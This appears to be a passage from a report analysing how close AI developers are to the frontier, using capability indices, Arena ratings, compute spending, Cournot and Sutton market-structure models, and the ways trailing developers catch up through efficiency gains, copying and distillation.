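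The remaining difference can arise because the frontier moves in steps. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026 with a score of 153.2, about 8 points below the frontier. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 on 18 November, so by the look-back method Qwen was 182 days behind. If Qwen had scored 0.3 points higher, the first model to match it would have been GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and the lag would have been 23 days shorter. At its average pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes only about eight days to gain 0.3 points.

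Converting a score gap into a lag also ignores the time since the leader's last release. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed at 31 points from 9 November to 3 December, so a lag calculated from it would not have changed. The lag measured by the look-back method grew by 24 days over the same period.

The four-month figure is better for judging whether two developers are distinguishable, because it allows for error in the scores. The stricter six-month rule is easier to apply to a forecast that has to come out true or false on a fixed date. Mixing the two would be a mistake, since the choice of rule alone changes the lag from four months to six.

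Other estimates are similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), relying on other organisations' data, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Researchers disagree about the trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) argue that a single continuous series is misleading because each test suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks. Using a separate set of tests for each era, they found that the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model halved with each new era. In their account, a leading company opens a gap at the start of an era and the others close it by copying the advance.

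Three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on which model the researchers count as the start of each era. They also measure how quickly followers match the first model of each era, while Epoch measures followers' average distance from the frontier. By the time an open-weight model matches the first reasoning model, the leader may have released three better ones. Followers could therefore match each era's first model sooner even if their average distance stayed the same or, as Epoch found, grew slightly.

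Ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, fit the idea of a cycle. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best closed model was 174 points ahead of the best open-weight model in May 2023, 7 points ahead in August 2024 and 49 points ahead in March 2026. The gap widened again when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

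### American and Chinese models

Most of the leading companies are American, so the gap between American and Chinese models shows whether a second country is close to the frontier. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap "has effectively closed". In March 2026, the best American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 (rated 1,503), led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464), by 39 points. A year earlier, DeepSeek-R1 had come within 5 points of the leader.

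Arena ratings work like chess ratings. Under the usual formula, voters should prefer a model that is *d* points ahead in 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons. A model with a 39-point lead should win 56 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for two equal models. Stanford HAI also expresses the gap as 2.7 per cent, but that figure means little because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but reduce the percentage gap to 1.6 per cent.

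Developers look less evenly matched on the ECI. Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the June table, was six months behind when Alibaba released it, and no Chinese model has ever led the index. This is compatible with the Arena result because Arena voters mostly judge everyday requests, which both models probably handle well. A model could therefore be six months behind on harder tests and still win 44 per cent of the votes.

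Bloomberg Intelligence reported a smaller gap. Its analyst Robert Lea wrote on 5 October 2026 that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind their American rivals, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The latest figure is based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

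The gap is small partly because LiveBench scores cannot exceed 100. It is larger when measured by points lost, since DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14 per cent more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. The narrowing from 15 to 3 per cent within a year is too large for the 100-point cap alone to explain. However, the narrowing depends on a single Chinese model that ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

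Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind in December, is Chinese too, so China as a whole was at most about three months behind on the Progress Index. That is half of Qwen's lag on the ECI in May, but the indices are different, so the comparison is weak evidence that China was catching up. The change on the Progress Index alone was smaller. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in the summer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

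### Harder and longer tasks

Followers' models tend to do worse on some tasks than their overall scores suggest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on two kinds of hacking test. In the first, models had up to five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

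The second kind of test was a simulated attack on an entire network. One such attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. AISI therefore puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

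AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. But the four to seven months are how long open-weight models took to match models from late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and open-weight developers might need longer to match those.

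Kimi K3's position relative to other models varies widely depending on the measure. NDTV reported that it topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of Moonshot launching it in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so. It was 95 days behind on the Progress Index. AISI and its American counterpart then tested it on developing attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

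The relative performance of leading companies also varies by task. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9 to 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, after losing to it on software engineering. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8. If robot control became the most important capability, developers might look much less evenly matched than they do on a general index.

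The indices disagree about which companies are close. In March 2026, Arena ranked Anthropic first, xAI second, Google third and OpenAI fourth, all within 22 points. On the ECI, OpenAI was first that month, and the model that xAI released in April was more than eight months behind. Whether a forecast about xAI comes true could therefore depend on the index used.

### Indices of concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the index is 5,200, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above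 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for AI models in three ways, with data up to July 2026.

| Shares of | Index | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases, by developer (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on one platform, by developer (July 2026) | 1,149 | 9 |
| Model releases, by country (2023) | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Model releases, by country (2026, up to July) | 5,539 | 1.8 |

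AI looks far from concentrated by developer, but it is highly concentrated by country. American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 models that Akimitsu counted for 2025. The country-level Herfindahl-Hirschman index for 2026, 5,539, is provisional because it is based on only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give exactly that value, so a single country may account for most of the releases.

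The index for developers measures how many models each one released, so it is weak evidence of whether they are comparably capable. A company that publishes ten mediocre models gets a larger share than one that publishes only the best model in the world. Akimitsu's data include 164 "frontier" models in a single year, a much looser use of the word than this report's. In 2025, releases of large models were as spread out as if 20 developers had each released the same number, but only two companies led the ECI that year.

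The usage figure has a similar weakness, and it comes from only one platform, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese models handled about 66 per cent of the activity there in July 2026, although the best of them had been seven months behind on the ECI in June.

### What the tests leave out

Developers can raise a model's test score by more than they improve its capabilities. Test questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may train specifically for the kinds of questions on a test. Stanford HAI describes criticism of Meta for using specially adapted versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings and possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. It also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to Arena itself.

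Developers' efforts to raise their scores on public tests distort the measured gaps only if some developers try harder than others. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. The most likely explanation is that their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. If so, the true lag is longer than four months.

Scores close to a test's maximum also hide gaps between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the best models' scores rose from about 60 per cent of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A combined index such as the ECI is less affected because it can include new, harder tests, but adding them changes the scores of older models, as happened with Grok 4.

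Unreleased models are the largest omission. Epoch's table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score because the index relies on public results, and there were too few for that model. AISI had tested Mythos Preview by April 2026, two months before Anthropic released Fable 5. If the index had included a score for it, Anthropic might have taken the lead from OpenAI that spring.

Companies have other reasons not to offer everything they have built to all customers. Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but lacks some of the safeguards. Anthropic also reports that its engineers used the new model on large software projects before its release.

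The difference between the public lag and the real lag depends on how long each developer keeps its models private. If the leader keeps a model private for three months and the follower for one, a public lag of four months corresponds to a real lag of six (4 + 3 − 1). If both wait equally long, the public lag is accurate. A change in these delays could look like a change in capability. For example, if the leader began testing its models for five months before release, while the follower's delay and the real lag stayed the same, the public lag would fall from four months to two and the follower would seem to be catching up.

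## The cost of the frontier and how many developers can pay it

Several developers can stay close to the frontier only if several can afford to. The largest expense is usually *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic's sales have also grown quickly, so the rising cost doesn't by itself show that fewer developers can pay it.

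### Free entry and fixed costs

Suppose customers spend a total of *S* a year on a product, and every firm that makes it pays a fixed cost of *F* a year, however much it sells. In the standard Cournot model, identical firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as they produce more. If there are *N* firms, each gets *S*/*N* of the spending and keeps a fraction 1/*N* of that revenue after production costs. With two firms, for example, each keeps half of its revenue, and with ten, each keeps a tenth. Each firm therefore has *S*/*N*² left to cover its fixed cost.

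New firms enter as long as *S*/*N*² is larger than *F*. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives *N* = √(*S*/*F*).

| Total spending (*S*) | Fixed cost per firm (*F*) | Number of firms (*N*) | Revenue per firm | Left after production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 16 |

If a sixth firm entered the market in the top row, each firm would have only 2.8 left to pay a fixed cost of 4. A market four times as large can support only twice as many firms, because the extra competition lowers prices. If the fixed cost also quadruples, the number of firms doesn't rise.

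The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why fixed costs often grow with the market. Technology determines some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, but firms choose how much to spend on others, such as research and advertising, to make their products more attractive. Sutton called these *endogenous sunk costs*, because firms set them and can't recover the money if the product fails. In a larger market, a better product brings in more revenue, so each firm has a reason to spend more on quality, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers. The extra revenue then pays for better products instead of supporting more firms.

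In a simple version of Sutton's model, improving quality by 1 per cent raises a firm's fixed cost by *β* per cent, and customers buy whatever offers the most quality for its price. Firms improve their products until a further improvement would cost more than it earned, and new firms enter until none makes a profit. These conditions give 2(*N* − 1)²/*N* = *β*, where *N* is the number of firms, so *N* doesn't depend on how much customers spend in total. If *β* is 6.4, the market has room for five firms whether customers spend 100 or 400, but in the larger market each firm's fixed cost is 16 instead of 4 and its product is about 24 per cent better.

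The number of firms depends on how expensive it is to improve quality, which *β* measures. If *β* is 1, there is room for only two firms, because a firm that can improve its product cheaply gains a lot by outspending its rivals. If *β* is 16.2, there is room for ten. Diminishing returns to compute could therefore leave room for more leading AI developers, because they make quality more expensive to improve. Nobody can measure *β* for AI directly, because a model's quality has no natural unit.

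### What economists expected

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) was an early argument that AI would have "very few market leaders and intense competition behind the frontier". Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses.

Vipra and Korinek start from the difference between fixed and running costs. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as a model gets more users. The same model can also plan holidays and check code, which makes one general developer cheaper than several specialised ones. Researchers who can build the best models are scarce, but many more engineers can build slightly worse ones. Vipra and Korinek didn't think the costs of 2023 were high enough to keep rivals out for long,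 but they expected larger models to create a serious barrier.

They also pointed out that a single producer would be most efficient, because companies that train separate models for the same tasks duplicate each other's costs. An industry is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more can. If training costs *F* and each use costs *c*, one developer can supply *Q* uses for *F* + *cQ*, while two developers would together spend 2*F* + *cQ*.

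A natural monopoly in this sense can still have many firms. In the top row of the table above, five firms survive even though they pay a total of 20 in fixed costs, where a single firm would have paid 4. The definition also assumes that one firm's product can replace another's and that a single firm can serve everybody.

In 2024, Jon Schmid and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out a fuller test for natural monopoly in AI. According to Coggle's outline of their report, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, they established general criteria for a natural monopoly, described how developers produce foundation models, adapted the criteria to that process and applied them to the existing market for models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

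There is now some direct evidence on whether one firm could serve everybody. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts to prepare for selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company reported that customers consistently wanted more than its compute could supply. A developer that can't serve all of its own customers leaves room for others, however low its average cost would be if it could serve them all.

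Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised their account of the market in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a year after their first paper. They reported that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Arena. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of Elon Musk founding it, which they took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. They still thought economies of scale could concentrate it later.

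Not all 16 developers were at the frontier. The original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and matching an old model gets cheaper every year. The top four developers were closer together. Arena voters would have preferred the fourth-ranked developer's model to the first's in about 42 per cent of comparisons.

The forecast of a small top tier has held up well so far. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models, and only these three have led the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4 came out. But the top tier has not shrunk to one company, and others have joined it. Meta, Moonshot and Amazon each came within six months of the frontier on at least one index in 2026. Staying that close seems harder, because by June 2026 xAI's best model was at least ten months behind.

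### What the leaders spend

A developer's fixed cost is much larger than the cost of training one model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released. Anthropic's accounts don't separate experiments from final training. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. About two-thirds of the spending was therefore closer to a fixed cost, though Anthropic could choose to raise or lower it.

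OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both companies rent most of their compute, so the owners of the data centres pay the initial costs. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

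The table below shows how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. Epoch AI measures it by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The shares are of the five developers' combined total.

| Developer | Compute (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
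| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

OpenAI had almost three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it had more than Google DeepMind. The ranking by compute differs from the ranking by capability. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but by June its best model was six months behind the frontier and Anthropic's was less than two. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet Moonshot was only three months behind the frontier in December. If followers can get close to the leader for much less than the leader spends, the market can support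 more developers than the leader's costs suggest.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers in the table used roughly 38 per cent of them. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other things. A new entrant with enough money could have rented some of this compute.

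This reserve could shrink quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew this fast, a rival would have to outbid them for chips as well as find the money to train its models. The illustration assumes both growth rates last for five years, which would be hard because the companies' growth would have to slow as they approached the world total.

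### Whether revenue covers the cost

Revenue and compute spending have grown at similar rates. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose 14-fold in two years, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which compounds to 9-fold and 16-fold over two years.

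Under the free-entry formula, a market that could support five developers at the start of this period could support between 4.7 and 6.3 at the end (5 × √(14.3/16) and 5 × √(14.3/9)). This is close to what Sutton's argument would predict, which is that the market grows much larger while the number of leaders stays about the same. The estimate is rough because it uses two companies' revenue as a proxy for all spending on AI, and because some of the compute is used to serve customers.

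The formula also gives an estimate of how many developers the market could support in 2026. By August the two companies' combined revenue had reached $105 billion a year. Two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending comes to about $27 billion a year. The square root of 105/27 is about 2, so the market could support about two developers. Doubling the $105 billion to allow for Google, Meta and everyone else would raise the estimate only to 2.8.

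By December, however, at least five companies were within six months of the frontier on some measure. Several things could explain the difference. Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising revenue, investors are willing to fund losses now in the hope of later profits, and followers may spend far less than Anthropic. The formula also estimates only how many firms can recover their costs, and more may compete for years before some give up.

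Profit margins also suggest a market with few effective competitors. In the Cournot model, five equal firms would each keep 20 per cent of their revenue after production costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 per cent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 per cent after also deducting marketing and payments to resellers. A year earlier, it kept 12 per cent after serving costs. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described prices that barely covered developers' running costs.

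The shortage of compute explains part of the change, since a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut prices. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. High margins should attract new developers if they can get enough chips.

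Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

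A long slowdown would probably reduce the number of leading developers, as shakeouts have in other industries. A leader that had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute could be in more trouble than a follower that had committed little, and might lose its lead as it cut back on research.

### What could keep more developers at the frontier

Revenue growth helps developers only if the money arrives before their bills are due or someone lends them the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. This is weaker evidence for smaller developers, because lenders are more willing to finance a company that already has a leading model and fast-growing sales.

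Companies that already own data centres are best placed to enter. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Epoch AI had no good estimate of how much compute Microsoft and Amazon use for their own frontier models but thought it could be a lot.

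Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon earn money when their customers' models succeed, even if their own models don't lead. This gives them less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to pay whatever it takes to stay at the frontier. Their money is also limited. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

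Governments could also pay. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sorts possible futures by whether public or private money funds the training of foundation models. How a government pays would greatly affect the number of developers. If it refunded half of every developer's spending on quality, in Sutton's model each would spend twice as much and the number of developers would stay the same. If it instead guaranteed the survival of one national developer, there could be one more than the market would support. A government worried about depending on foreign AI would be more likely to choose the guarantee.

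Demand for specialised models would weaken the pressure to outspend everyone else. Sutton's argument is strongest when the same improvement attracts customers across the market. If robot makers and law firms want different things, a developer that spends heavily on legal reasoning won't attract many robot makers. But Vipra and Korinek argue that one model can serve many uses, which would help sustain the pressure to outspend.

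Customers may want more than one supplier. Vipra and Korinek warned that a developer could cut off access to its model, with disastrous results for businesses that depended on it. A company that fears this has a reason to pay for a second model even if the first is better. Cloud platforms make it easier to use both, since Amazon offers OpenAI's models as well as Claude. Demand for a backup probably helps the second and third developers much more than the tenth. The backup also doesn't need to be at the frontier if customers use it mainly for easy tasks.

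### Consolidation by decision

The number of developers can fall even when all of them could afford to continue. Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in April 2023. According to Vipra and Korinek, it did so primarily to avoid duplicating work. When xAI became part of SpaceX, by contrast, the number of developers stayed the same, and xAI gained a much richer owner.

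In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal shows how a developer with valuable data centres could leave the frontier without going bankrupt, by renting them to a company that makes better use of them. xAI was also planning a large expansion of Colossus 2, so the deal didn't mean it was giving up on frontier models.

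Shared infrastructure may also limit how independent the leading developers are. Anthropic relies on chips and data centres from Google and Amazon, which compete with it. If either stopped supplying it, Anthropic could lose much of its ability to train new models, though the cloud companies could also lose money as its investors and suppliers. They in turn depend on a few manufacturers, and Akimitsu found that a single company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. That monopoly doesn't give any AI developer an advantage as long as all of them can get chips made with the machines, but an export control that cut off one country's developers could give the others an advantage.

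A government could combine developers for security reasons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot went well, and then "fold in remaining projects". Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by large companies or single states.

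Cost is central to Belfield's case. He expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which no start-up, university or open-source group could raise without a large technology company as a partner. He acknowledged that his case would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to train them with far less compute.

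A joint project could also produce a larger lead than any company has now. Together, the five developers in the compute table used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Developers have increased the compute in frontier models by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, so combining the five developers' compute would be worth about 11 months of growth at that rate. That lead would exceed a six-month limit if capability depended mainly on compute and the project could use all of its compute as effectively as OpenAI does. But large joint projects often lose time to coordination, and this one would still have to serve the five companies' customers.

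Competition authorities might block a merger between two leading companies, but would be less likely to stop a project their own government organised. Such a project would not necessarily make the field unipolar. If it had absorbed every American company that was within six months of the frontier in December 2026, Moonshot would still have been three months behind Anthropic's best public model. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of his plan, so for some time there could be one developer for the United States and its allies and at least one in China.

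## How trailing developers catch up

Trailing developers such as Moonshot can get close to the frontier on much smaller budgets than the leader's because each level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year and because they can copy some of what the leader had to discover. How close they can stay depends on how much of the leader's advantage comes from methods, which they can copy, rather than computing power, which they have to buy or rent.

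### The falling cost of a given capability

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper as chips provide more computing power per dollar and better training methods need less computing power for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines these two effects into *compute efficiency*, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. In 2017, training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of almost fourfold a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

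Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every developer gets more from the same budget, so the developers with the most money reach new capabilities first.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls to a third each year. After two years it costs about $11 million (100 ÷ 3²). A developer with a fixed budget of $10 million can afford it after 2.1 years, and one with $1 million after 4.2 years. But after two years, the leader's $100 million also buys nine times as much *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better chips and methods. If the leader also triples its budget every year, it has 81 times as much.

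The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of a follower's lag. If the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the effective compute of both grows *G*-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's current level after log *R* ÷ log *G* years. With a tenfold disadvantage and fixed budgets, *G* is 3 and the lag is 25 months. If both developers triple their budgets every year, *G* is 9 and the lag falls to 13 months, because the follower needs less time to multiply its effective compute by ten.

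A tenfold disadvantage in compute spending is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. Trailing developers therefore seem to do better than their budgets alone would suggest.

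### Copied methods and departing staff

Trailing developers used to learn a lot from the leaders' publications. In 2019, OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in detail, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues judged that, by then, efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

A follower can also benefit just from learning that something is possible. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Within seven months, and before DeepMind had published the full method, a small academic team built a similar program that scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing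 power for its reasoning model R1 as OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is partly a guess.

Followers in these examples seem to have moved faster than rivals in other industries, who typically learned the details of a new product about a year after it appeared. But these examples are well-known successes, and nobody has counted the methods that followers failed to reproduce.

Even if a trailing developer understood everything about a new model on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months. It would usually need to run experiments as well. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for the final training of their models, so they are evidently doing more than repeating known methods.

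Copying also helps the leaders. They read their rivals' papers and can study open-weight models as easily as anyone else. Researchers move both to and from the leading developers, which can usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

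### Open weights, distillation and shared suppliers

An open-weight release gives followers a finished model to build on, so they don't have to pay for the original training. AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies took only about six months to roughly match the best open-weight models, and that some of them had started only after DeepSeek's success. However, those open-weight models were themselves behind the frontier.

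Followers still need hardware to run and modify the models they download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. The weights are free, but few organisations have enough chips to continue training a model that large.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A trailing developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model, using about 800,000 examples from it to train smaller models, some of which Alibaba had originally released with open weights. The table shows how the smaller models scored on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

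| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled copy of R1 kept most of its ability, but the smallest lost more than half. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other tasks. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of work will probably still need large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error.

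Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably by less than a factor of ten. If a developer with a tenfold compute disadvantage needed only a third of the compute it would otherwise need, its lag in the earlier calculation would fall from 13 months to just under seven. That matches the average Chinese lag, but the inputs are too rough for the match to mean much. Distillation mostly helps a developer approach the frontier. To overtake the leader, the follower would need better methods of its own or more compute.

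Shared suppliers also help trailing developers, though less visibly. Many developers buy chips from the same manufacturers or rent them from the same cloud companies, so they all benefit when a new generation of chips offers more computing power per dollar. For the chips that machine-learning researchers use, computing power per dollar has roughly doubled every two years. The benefit is not quite equal, because companies that design their own chips, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, probably get new chips earlier and at lower cost.

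### Whether diminishing returns make developers converge

Even a developer whose budget never grows might eventually come close to the best models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that extra compute improves a model by less and less, so a huge advantage in spending ends up making little difference. They call models trained on small budgets "meek".

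They measure performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They take the formula relating loss *L* to effective compute *C* from earlier research: *L* = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30 per cent of the rest.

The model starts with two developers who each spend $1,000. Every year, better chips multiply both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better methods multiply it by 2.8. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, while the other keeps spending $1,000. These assumptions give the following results.

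| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Small developer's budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though its budget keeps growing much faster. But the small developer's lag in time keeps growing. The small developer's effective compute rises 3.9-fold a year and the leader's rises 14-fold, so the small developer falls almost six months further behind each year. After ten years, it reaches the level that the leader passed 4.8 years earlier. If developers count as comparably capable only when they are within six months of each other, these two stop being comparable after about a year.

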